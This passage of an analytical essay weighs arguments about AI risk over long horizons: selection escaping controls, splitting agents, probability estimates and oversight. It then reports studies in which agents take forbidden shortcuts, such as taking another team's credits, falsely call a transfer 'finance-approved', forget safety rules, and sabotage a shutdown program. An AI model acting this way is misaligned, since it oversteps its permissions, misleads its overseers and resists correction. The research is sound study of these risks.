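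Defenders and critics both call step 5 the crux. In the earlier example, step 5 is the claim that a system can never remove growth-oriented parts as fast as they spread. Ellen's reason is that a system can correct only the effects it can detect, model and evaluate, whereas selection works through every physical effect that helps a part persist. Petillo adds that small errors in a model sometimes cancel out, as errors about individual atoms do when we predict the pressure of a gas, and sometimes grow exponentially, as they do when we predict the paths of three bodies orbiting each other. He doesn't say which comparison better fits the world that a superintelligence would have to manage.

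Even if the world is more like the three bodies, control could still work. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting who will open the door. Similarly, a system might control its growth-oriented parts by checking a few things they all need, such as electricity, even if it could not foresee most of what they did. Ellen makes the good objection that checks favour whatever escapes them. Suppose the system removes 6 per cent of its growth-oriented parts each year, but the checks cannot detect one in a thousand of them. The detectable parts dwindle, while the others grow at 5 per cent a year and take over after 566 years, instead of 425 without the checks.

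This makes step 5 possible, but its defenders claim it is necessarily true. Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post. When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, a defender replied that there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until readers understood the argument in outline.

### Time, errors and restraint

One critic assumed that the proofs were correct but relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising do not assume infinite time or "timescales so long as to not matter". Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in under 500 years, although life took 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could start a mass extinction. Machines could reuse functions that people had already built, copy code almost instantly, and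 reproduce hardware in days or months. Ellen also expects them to change the planet more because its present state is further from what they need.

These are reasons to think machines could evolve quickly, but they don't yield the figure of 500 years. For growth-oriented parts to go from a billionth of a system to half of it in that time, they would need an advantage of about 4.2 per cent a year after accounting for removals. Neither Ellen nor Petillo gives a removal rate, so the same reasons are compatible with those parts never spreading.

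Another critic accepted that some errors are inevitable but denied that they must compound. The critic argued that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well below the system's limits, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. A defender replied that a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight even after two crashes had led to stricter controls, and argued that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. The example shows that strict controls can miss problems, but not that the misses accumulate, and engineers usually learn from such failures.

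A critic of Ellen's post proposed that a superintelligence could use checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, and have its many copies inspect one another. A 64-bit checksum misses a random change only about once in 18 billion billion times, so accidental copying errors need not be a serious problem. Ellen replied that correcting flipped bits is very different from correcting what a neural network has learned, or the combined effects of an automated economy. He is right that a checksum can only confirm that a program has not changed, and a learning system is supposed to change. A system could freeze the parts that matter most, but it might then fall behind rivals that kept learning.

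A third objection is that the pressure exists but could be resisted. A critic pointed out to Ellen that India's Hindu majority has long refused to eat cows, though people could gain by doing so, and suggested that a civilisation of AIs could have an equally durable culture of restraint. Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows and people need similar conditions to live, and that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal.

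His point about time is reasonable. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and machines that replaced their parts every month would go through as many generations in 13 years. But restraint doesn't have to be universal if the agents that practise it also act against those that don't. In the example with 6 per cent removals, some agents always want to expand, but their share still shrinks.

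A well-meaning superintelligence might work out the argument for itself and shut down before its values changed. Petillo thinks this could work if the system were still inside a laboratory. If it already ran much of the world, shutting down might make things worse, since the parts hardest to switch off would be left running.

### Splitting one agent into many

In another exchange with Ellen, a critic accepted that an agent might have at least some fixed chance of going badly wrong each year. The critic asked why it couldn't split into several agents with roughly uncorrelated failures, each controlling part of the resources. The others could then restrain any one that failed, much as a democracy can survive one person going mad when a dictatorship might not.

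Ellen answered that this assumes stable boundaries between agents. People have separate bodies and communicate slowly, but parts of a single machine network might have no clear borders. One part could fail by hijacking another, so their failures would be correlated. He also doubted that the remaining parts could always restrain one that had gained an advantage, and noted that the citizens of a democracy all have similar needs. The critic gave up on the discussion soon afterwards, and neither of them had quantified the disagreement.

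Suppose three agents each have a one per cent chance of failing in any year, and disaster follows only if all three fail in the same year. Otherwise, the survivors repair the damage. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over a thousand years, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures have a common cause, such as a flaw in software that all three run, and that it always disables all three at once. Each agent is as reliable as before, but the common cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year. This makes the yearly chance of disaster about a thousand times higher, and the chance of a disaster within a thousand years is 63 per cent. Adding seven more agents with the same flaw would make almost no difference.

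Failure can also spread from one agent to the others. If a failed agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking over the other two before they can react, the risk from this route is about 0.3 per cent a year, which is still lower than the risk of relying on a single agent. If the chance of a takeover were above about 34 per cent, three agents would be *more* dangerous than one, because any of the three could fail and take over the others.

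So Ellen is right that we can't just multiply the failure rates. The critic's proposal could still reduce the risk considerably if the agents had different designs, separate hardware and little access to each other. Pointing out that failures can be correlated isn't enough to show that splitting can't work. Ellen would have to show that no design can make it rare for failures to share a cause or spread from one agent to another.

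### One civilisation is enough

Astronomers debated a much larger version of the selection argument decades earlier. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from the fact that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He imagined a species that sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, after which each colony sends out its own. They would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years if they didn't pause between voyages, or in roughly twice that time if the pauses were about as long as the voyages. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, so if other civilisations existed, at least one should have arrived by now. Hart concluded that ours is probably the first.

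Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines that build copies of themselves at each star. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) quotes his estimate that such machines could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of his day. Ellery (2022) notes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the machines would keep spreading even if the civilisation that launched them died out.

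An explanation based on motives has to hold for every civilisation at every time, not just for the typical one. Hart considered the suggestion that advanced beings prefer spiritual contemplation to travel. He wrote that this might explain why the inhabitants of some planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants did so a thousand years later, or why everyone else did too.

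*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 reply to Tipler. Sagan and Newman argued that self-replicating probes would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them. They also defended their earlier calculation about living colonists. They reasoned that a civilisation that lasts must have low population growth, and would therefore spread so slowly that filling the Galaxy could take about as long as the Galaxy has existed. If its colonising phase lasted less than three million years, we should not expect it to have reached Earth.

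Their case for prudence faces Hart's objection. If there have been 10,000 civilisations, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of never building such probes, the chance that all of them refrained is effectively zero. Even if each had a 99.99 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that all did would be only 37 per cent. With only ten civilisations, a 99 per cent chance for each would give about a 90 per cent chance that all refrained.

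The number of civilisations that tried would not matter if they all faced the same obstacle, such as copying errors that built up until every fleet of probes stopped working. Ellery argues that error-correcting codes could keep the probes' programs intact for the 24 generations needed to cover the whole Galaxy. He calculates that this many generations would produce 424 billion probes if each probe made two copies. He would also store the programs in a read-only form, so that the probes could not change their instructions by learning. If he is right, evolution need not ruin the probes or make them dangerous, which weakens Sagan and Newman's reason for not building them.

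### What the empty sky shows

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to the whole universe. In his model, each galaxy has the same small, constant chance per year of producing an expander, which then spreads in all directions at a fixed speed and permanently fills whatever it reaches.

The mathematics is easiest in a universe that isn't itself expanding. An expander that started s years ago and spreads at speed u fills a sphere with a volume of (4π/3)u³s³. Adding up these volumes for all possible starting times over a period T shows that the expected number of expanders to have reached any given galaxy is proportional to T⁴. The chance that none has reached it is e raised to minus that number. Doubling the time multiplies the expected number by sixteen, whereas without spreading it would only double, as it does for an ordinary constant hazard. The expansion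 of the universe slows this growth, and in Kipping's approximation for a universe dominated by matter, doubling the time multiplies the number by about four.

He finds that if expanders travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one for every million galaxies would have been enough to fill half of the universe by now. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, one for every billion galaxies would have been enough.

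These results depend on expansion being permanent. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulate a galaxy in which settlements can die out, some planets are unsuitable, and the stars move. The galaxy still fills quickly in many cases, but it can then settle into a balance in which new settlements replace dead ones and some suitable planets stay empty. As a simple illustration, suppose each settlement lasts 20,000 years on average and sends a mission every 10,000 years to a random suitable planet, founding a new settlement if the planet is empty. The settled share of suitable planets then levels off at one half. Earth could be among the empty ones, or it could have had visitors so long ago that geology has erased the traces.

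Fact A is also less certain than Hart assumed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Robert Freitas, a pioneer of the idea of self-replicating probes, who objected that the argument works only if we would have noticed any probes in the solar system. Ellery, who thinks Hart and Tipler were right, concedes that nobody has mapped the solar system in enough detail to rule them out.

Our own existence is also difficult to use as evidence of how common expansion is. If expanders make the places they reach uninhabitable for beings like us, all such beings will find themselves in places expanders haven't reached, even if expanders have filled 99.9 per cent of the universe. Kipping accepts that, on one common way of reasoning about observers, our existence is therefore very weak evidence about how common expansion is. Another way of reasoning favours hypotheses under which more observers exist, and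 under it his model gives the most weight to a universe that is about 63 per cent full. He notes that there is no agreed theory for choosing between the two.

Setting that difficulty aside, an empty sky limits only how many civilisations have expanded, which depends on both how many have existed and what fraction of them expand. If 10,000 civilisations had existed in the Galaxy, and we would certainly have noticed any that expanded, seeing none would suggest that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of civilisations do so. If ours is the first, as Hart believed, the sky would be equally empty whether one civilisation in a million goes on to expand or all of them do.

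## Can probability judgements about unbounded time be trusted?

Suppose that every year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that some AI system will begin an irreversible expansion of its resources. The chance that this happens within a thousand years is then 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent instead, the chance over a thousand years is under 10 per cent. Whether the event is likely within a thousand years therefore depends on which yearly figure is closer to the truth, and at present we have no evidence that shows which one is. Five years without the event would be 99.5 per cent likely under the higher figure and 99.95 per cent likely under the lower one, so five such years would give us almost no reason to prefer either.

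### What a longer horizon does to a range

People who don't know a hazard may still be able to put limits on it. The table shows the lowest and highest cumulative probabilities under two sets of limits.

| Horizon | Yearly hazard between 0 and 0.1% | Yearly hazard between 0.01% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 to 1% | 0.1% to 1% |
| 100 years | 0 to 9.5% | 1% to 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 0 to 63% | 9.5% to 63% |
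| 10,000 years | 0 to 99.995% | 63% to 99.995% |
| 100,000 years | 0 to almost 100% | 99.995% to almost 100% |

In the middle column, a longer horizon raises only the upper end of the probability range. After 10,000 years the probability could be anything from zero to over 99.99 per cent, so the extra time makes us less certain of the outcome without making it likely.

With a lower limit above zero, the range widens to about 70 percentage points after some 2,600 years, then narrows as both ends approach certainty. The accumulation argument works in that column, but the fact that a behaviour isn't ruled out doesn't by itself justify the lower limit. Yampolskiy's forecast that attackers will outpace defenders would justify one, if it is right.

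Averaging over the range doesn't help much. If every hazard between zero and one in a thousand is equally likely, the cumulative probability over 10,000 years is 90 per cent. If the hazard is instead equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one in a billion and one in a thousand, it is 21 per cent. Both look like fair ways to express ignorance, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

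*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends giving more than one number. ("P(doom)" means the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad.) Its example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of the faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures the evidence for rolling a star, and it is 1/6 because you know of one star. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against, and it is 4/6 because you know of only two blank faces. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, since a third of the faces you have seen have stars.

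The claim that a behaviour cannot be ruled out concerns its Plausibility. With no evidence either way, Plausibility is 1 and Belief is 0, so someone who argues from the fact that a behaviour cannot be ruled out treats its Plausibility as if it were its Belief. A single probability can hide the difference. Lohn points out that an expert who says 25 per cent may have strong evidence on both sides, or may be 99.6 per cent ignorant, with 0.1 per cent belief that the event will happen and 0.3 per cent that it will not.

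### No reference class, no theory, no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound basis for even a short-range estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They consider the three ways a forecaster could try to justify such an estimate and think all three fail.

Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths already caused by AI would probably give a very low chance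 of extinction, but the trend would describe present technology, not the systems people worry about.

A good theory can help us estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. No recorded asteroid impact has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them, because physics relates an asteroid's size to how often asteroids of that size hit. We have no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technology and government.

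The remaining option is personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record gives us little reason to trust their estimates of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling them apart by their scores with 95 per cent confidence would still take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

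In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and proven forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about risks to humanity. Few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. If we treat each answer as a constant annual risk and extend it over a thousand years, the middle half of the AI experts' answers widens to between 3 and 81 per cent.

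These objections are strong against anyone who offers a precise figure, but they don't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. This objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for their claim in a later essay, but they would need better methods than the ones they reject here.

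### How far ahead have forecasters been tested?

The best direct evidence covers only 25 years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years, using outcomes known by 2022. They squared the difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

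The average forecasting error grew by about 0.002 for each extra year ahead on nuclear weapons and by 0.005 on borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both non-specialists and a simple rule that used the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Part of the error grew because the questions got harder, not because forecasters had less skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, so the probability of a change is closer to one half, which makes it harder to score well.

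These results are weak evidence against the view that forecasting decades ahead is impossible. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slowly changing subjects to give them a reasonable chance of success.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war over longer periods. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5 per cent for the next ten years. If the risk stays constant, this compounds to 40 per cent over a century, which matches the average they gave for a century. The others gave an average of 13 per cent for ten years, which compounds to 75 per cent, but their average for the century was only 42 per cent. So the two groups almost agreed about the century, although their ten-year estimates differed by a factor of more than two. Such agreement between long-range forecasts can come from faulty compounding as easily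 as from knowledge. The specialists were more consistent, but nobody can check until 2097 whether they were more accurate.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in older forecasts of ten years or more and found few. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Most forecasters hadn't said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. He also checked the popular claim that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, and found that the measured decline in accuracy was smaller than he had assumed. A thousand-year horizon is forty times as long as any that Tetlock and colleagues could score.

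### Clueless about the effects of acting

Even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, we couldn't decide what to do without knowing how much each available action would change it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI there is no clear baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them.

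Philosophers call a more general version of this problem cluelessness. In an example by James Lenman, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do may have enormous effects that we cannot foresee. Hilary Greaves answered in 2016 that this needn't paralyse us, because the possibilities cancel out when we have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harm from one choice than from another. She thought the harder cases were those where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them.

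Limits on today's agents are plausibly a case of this harder kind. A strict budget might stop the server agent from ever learning that secret renting works, but it might also drive customers to a supplier with no safeguards. Over five years, the company can observe which effect is larger. Over a thousand years, each could set off a long series of further effects, and extending the analysis adds more effects to weigh without giving us a better way to weigh them.

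### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

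A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Extremely small probability estimates therefore deserve little trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with only a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster given a flaw, the risk would be at least 10²² times higher than that.

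The same reasoning applies to a claim that the server agent is safe. Its engineers might calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance of a payment getting past the bank's card block, but the chance that the bank will change its settings without telling them is much higher.

Doubt about an argument can lower a middling probability estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. Ord and colleagues note that, by the same logic, doubt lowers extremely high estimates. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this model is wrong, perhaps because the yearly risk shrinks as people learn, and that the probability of catastrophe over the whole period would then be 20 per cent. The overall probability of catastrophe falls to 92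 per cent, which is still terrible, but the chance of survival rises nearly 1,800-fold, to 8 per cent.

Yampolskiy's figure of more than 99 per cent leaves less than 1 per cent for the possibility that his argument is wrong and people survive. If people would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving in that case, he has to be more than 98 per cent sure that the argument is right, which is a lot of confidence to place in an argument based on an analogy with perpetual motion.

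Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations to find where it is most likely to fail. In the accumulation argument, the theory is ordinary probability and the calculation takes one line. Nearly all the doubt is about the model, which assumes that a hazard nobody has measured will persist for longer than any institution has lasted. A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt, but two calculations that both assume a constant hazard are not independent.

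The formula needs a value for the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no one can derive it from a model. Anyone who uses the formula therefore ends up with a guess. This is a fair criticism of the result's precision, but even a crude guess is enough to show that neither one in a trillion nor 99.995 per cent is a figure to act on.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

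One way to build an estimate is to break a large question into smaller ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
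- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The estimated chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25 per cent chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent.

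The optimist's and the pessimist's chances of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly call this a difference in the chance of survival, which differs by a factor of only about three.) The researchers conclude that strong optimism is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that powerful systems will emerge, the chance that alignment or oversight will then succeed must be more than 75 per cent to keep the risk below 5 per cent.

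Their case against oversight is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, so small risks add up over thousands of years. They also expect danger to outpace safety at some times and fall behind it at others, with enough dangerous periods in the long run to destroy us. We can convert the chances of success they consider for oversight into average yearly hazards. Over 3,000 years, the optimist's 90 per cent implies a hazard of about 0.0035 per cent a year, and the pessimist's 10 per cent implies about 0.077 per cent. Those two hazards are as hard to tell apart as the two at the start, so at least one of the four inputs is a guess about a quantity nobody can measure.

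The alignment input is also in dispute. Svarc's commentary, *Defending Alignment*, argues that the paper gives no good reason to reject a 90 per cent chance of success. Svarc points out that nation states have long-term goals that conflict with many people's interests, and that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. Someone who predicts destruction should describe how the conflict would lead to it.

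A list of survival stories may also be incomplete. Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* describes a world with many powerful AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a form of oversight, but someone who overlooks it will underestimate the chance of oversight. Dung therefore treats the resulting risk estimate as an upper limit. Arguments that describe particular routes to catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower limit because they may leave out other routes. Using both is a good idea, but they are limits only if people have assigned roughly correct probabilities to the scenarios they considered.

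How someone divides the question can affect the answer as much as what they know. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the sceptic Michael Shermer, who was reassured that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of steps and fails if any one of them does. With a 50 per cent chance for each step, four steps give 6.25 per cent and eight give 0.4 per cent. But we could also divide survival into steps, such as getting through each of the next thirty centuries. Even with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each century, humanity would have only a 21 per cent chance of surviving all thirty. If people give every step a moderate-sounding probability, whichever outcome they divide into more steps will look unlikely.

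A single average can also hide how widely the possible risks vary. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of ten or more. Suppose each of the four survival stories is equally likely to have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The average risk is again 6.25 per cent, but there is a 69 per cent chance that the true risk is below 1 per cent and a 6 per cent chance that it is 66 per cent. The average is still the relevant number for a single irreversible gamble, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to research than knowing that most of the danger comes from one case in sixteen, where all four stories have a 90 per cent chance of failing.

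### Deciding anyway

The usual reply to these doubts is that people still have to act. The company must either leave its agent running or switch it off, even if nobody states a probability.

A rough range is often enough to make a decision. If secret renting would cost the company a million dollars and a yearly audit would prevent it, a $5,000 audit is worth buying only if the hazard is above 0.5 per cent a year. A company that knows the hazard is below 0.1 per cent can decline the audit without a better estimate. If the audit cost $500, the threshold would be 0.05 per cent, which is inside the company's range, and only then would a better estimate be worth paying for. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The first commenter's added condition, that such policies should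 also hold up if the risk is high, seems necessary here too.

Choosing by expected value breaks down when the possible loss has no limit. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later turned into a dialogue, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you give his promise any fixed probability above zero, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

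A company that never assigns zero probability to a behaviour it has not ruled out can be manipulated by claims that pair a tiny probability with an enormous loss. Suppose a visitor says that leaving the agent on has one chance in 10²⁰ of destroying a future with 10³⁰ lives in it. The expected loss is ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, which outweighs any audit finding or budget concern. A second visitor can then say the same about switching the agent off. Long horizons make the problem worse because the number of future lives at stake grows with the horizon while the evidence stays the same.

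Not every concern about extinction is a Pascal's mugging. The tournament forecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent would mean an expected loss of about 30 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. The estimate may be wrong, but 0.38 per cent is not too small to take seriously, since people insure their houses against smaller chances.

An obvious remedy for Pascal's muggings is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. This works, but the result depends on how we group the risks. If a million companies each run an agent with an independent one in two million chance of expanding irreversibly this year, every company can ignore the risk from its own agent, yet the chance that at least one agent expands is 39 per cent. Applying the threshold to the combined risk solves that problem, but over unbounded time the total probability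 of almost any constant hazard exceeds the threshold.

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. It suits cases where one option is easy to reverse and the other isn't, since waiting a year to deploy an agent usually does less harm than being unable to recall it. But if failing to rule out a catastrophe were enough to forbid an action, the rule would forbid every action. Cappelen and colleagues note that sophisticated AI might lower the chance that something else destroys humanity, so nobody can rule out that *not* building it would lead to catastrophe. To give any guidance, the rule has to require some positive evidence of danger, and it then no longer relies only on the fact that catastrophe hasn't been ruled out.

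Deciding over a limited horizon fits the evidence best. If the yearly hazard is between 0 and 0.1 per cent, the chance of the event within five years is between 0 and 0.5 per cent, a range narrow enough for many decisions. After five years the company can decide again with whatever it has learned. Each renewal adds little risk, but at the upper limit two hundred five-year terms add up to the 63 per cent risk of a thousand years, so the company also needs a limit on the total risk across all terms. The company can sensibly estimate the hazard for only five years at a time, but it must still count losses that continue after that, because a lockout could be permanent.

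## How often do present agents behave this way?

A company estimating its server agent's hazard over the next five years can start with how present agents behave. Researchers have tested agents in simulated offices, and developers have begun to publish what their agents did when something went wrong. Measured rates range from zero in 168 runs to about 80 per cent, depending on the model, the situation and what the researchers counted.

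### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents take useful shortcuts in seven tasks. In the task most like the server agent's job, an agent has to keep a team's cloud services running when their budget is about to run out. It may scale the services down and request an extension. It also has a tool that takes credits from another team, which the rules forbid without the finance department's approval. In the other tasks, an agent can use a more privileged account, draw on a restricted reserve, override maintenance controls, disable the controls that would end a costly training run, keep a machine alive past its scheduled deletion, or leave hidden notes for later sessions.

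Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The researchers added two of these cases by hand. A program found the other 84 by inspecting the simulated computer, so the count doesn't depend on what the agents said about themselves. The table breaks down the 86 cases by version, using the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

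| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route open | 4 |
| The same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route blocked | 37 |

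Blocking the permitted route raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, which is good evidence that they took it because it was useful. To that extent, the results support Bostrom's view that agents pursue things that help them achieve their goals.

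The overall figure of 5.1 per cent combines different kinds of cases. In 18 of the 86 cases where the agent took the shortcut, the rules permitted it, so the agent did nothing wrong. Where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the permitted route was open, the rate was 17 in 840, or 2 per cent.

The models also differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they account for 66.3 per cent of all cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each, although a model that takes it 1 per cent of the time would have an 18 per cent chance of the same result.

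GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 faced the same blocked route, and both were still 500 credits short after scaling down the services. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

Most of the agents seem to have been trying to finish a job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had language models review the records of all 86 cases, and the reviewers confirmed that in 83 of them the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. Some agents then gave a false account of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

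If an agent had a constant 2 per cent chance of taking a forbidden shortcut on each task, it would be more likely than not to take at least one within 35 tasks. But taking one forbidden shortcut is very different from resource expansion. GLM-5.1 took exactly the 500 credits it lacked, and its task gave it no use for more. The tasks were also short and simulated, with no lasting memory and no real users, so even an agent disposed to build up resources over months could not have done so.

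In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), Hopman and colleagues tested for a more worrying behaviour, in which agents covertly pursue goals of their own. Their scenarios gave agents opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals from change. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Hopman's team found low rates under realistic conditions, but that the rates were very sensitive to phrases in the instructions that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. These low rates don't contradict the higher rates in the other study, because the two studies measure different things.

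### Forgetting an instruction

An agent can also break a rule because it has lost track of it. Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios like their inbox example, involving email, files, money and other everyday matters. Each scenario had 56 to 160 turns of harmless conversation between the safety rule and the request to resume the task. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4 per cent of runs. When the user restated the rule at the end, the figure was 1.0 per cent.

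The figure was also 1.0 per cent when the user didn't restate the rule but the conversation was short. GPT-5.5's rate therefore rose only when the rule was far back in the conversation and nobody repeated it. Under these conditions, four other large models broke the rule in 8.9 to 9.7 per cent of runs, and two small ones in 25 and 31 per cent.

These failures are not evidence of a drive to expand. An agent with such a drive would have as much reason to break a rule it had just read as one it had read a hundred messages ago. It would also gain nothing by deleting someone's emails without asking.

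Forgetting still matters over a long horizon, because an agent's history keeps growing. If the company tells its server agent in January never to open a new account without approval, thousands of messages may separate the agent from that instruction by June. The agent may then be more likely to open an unauthorised account, even though its goal is the same. This fault looks easier to fix than a bad goal. Shen and colleagues built a system that stores safety rules, puts the relevant ones back in front of the agent and checks each action before it takes effect. With this system, none of GPT-5.5's 515 test runs finished unsafely.

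### Do agents resist being switched off?

Survival is first on most lists of instrumental goals. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known test of it in 2025. Palisade gave models a series of arithmetic problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program so that they could finish.

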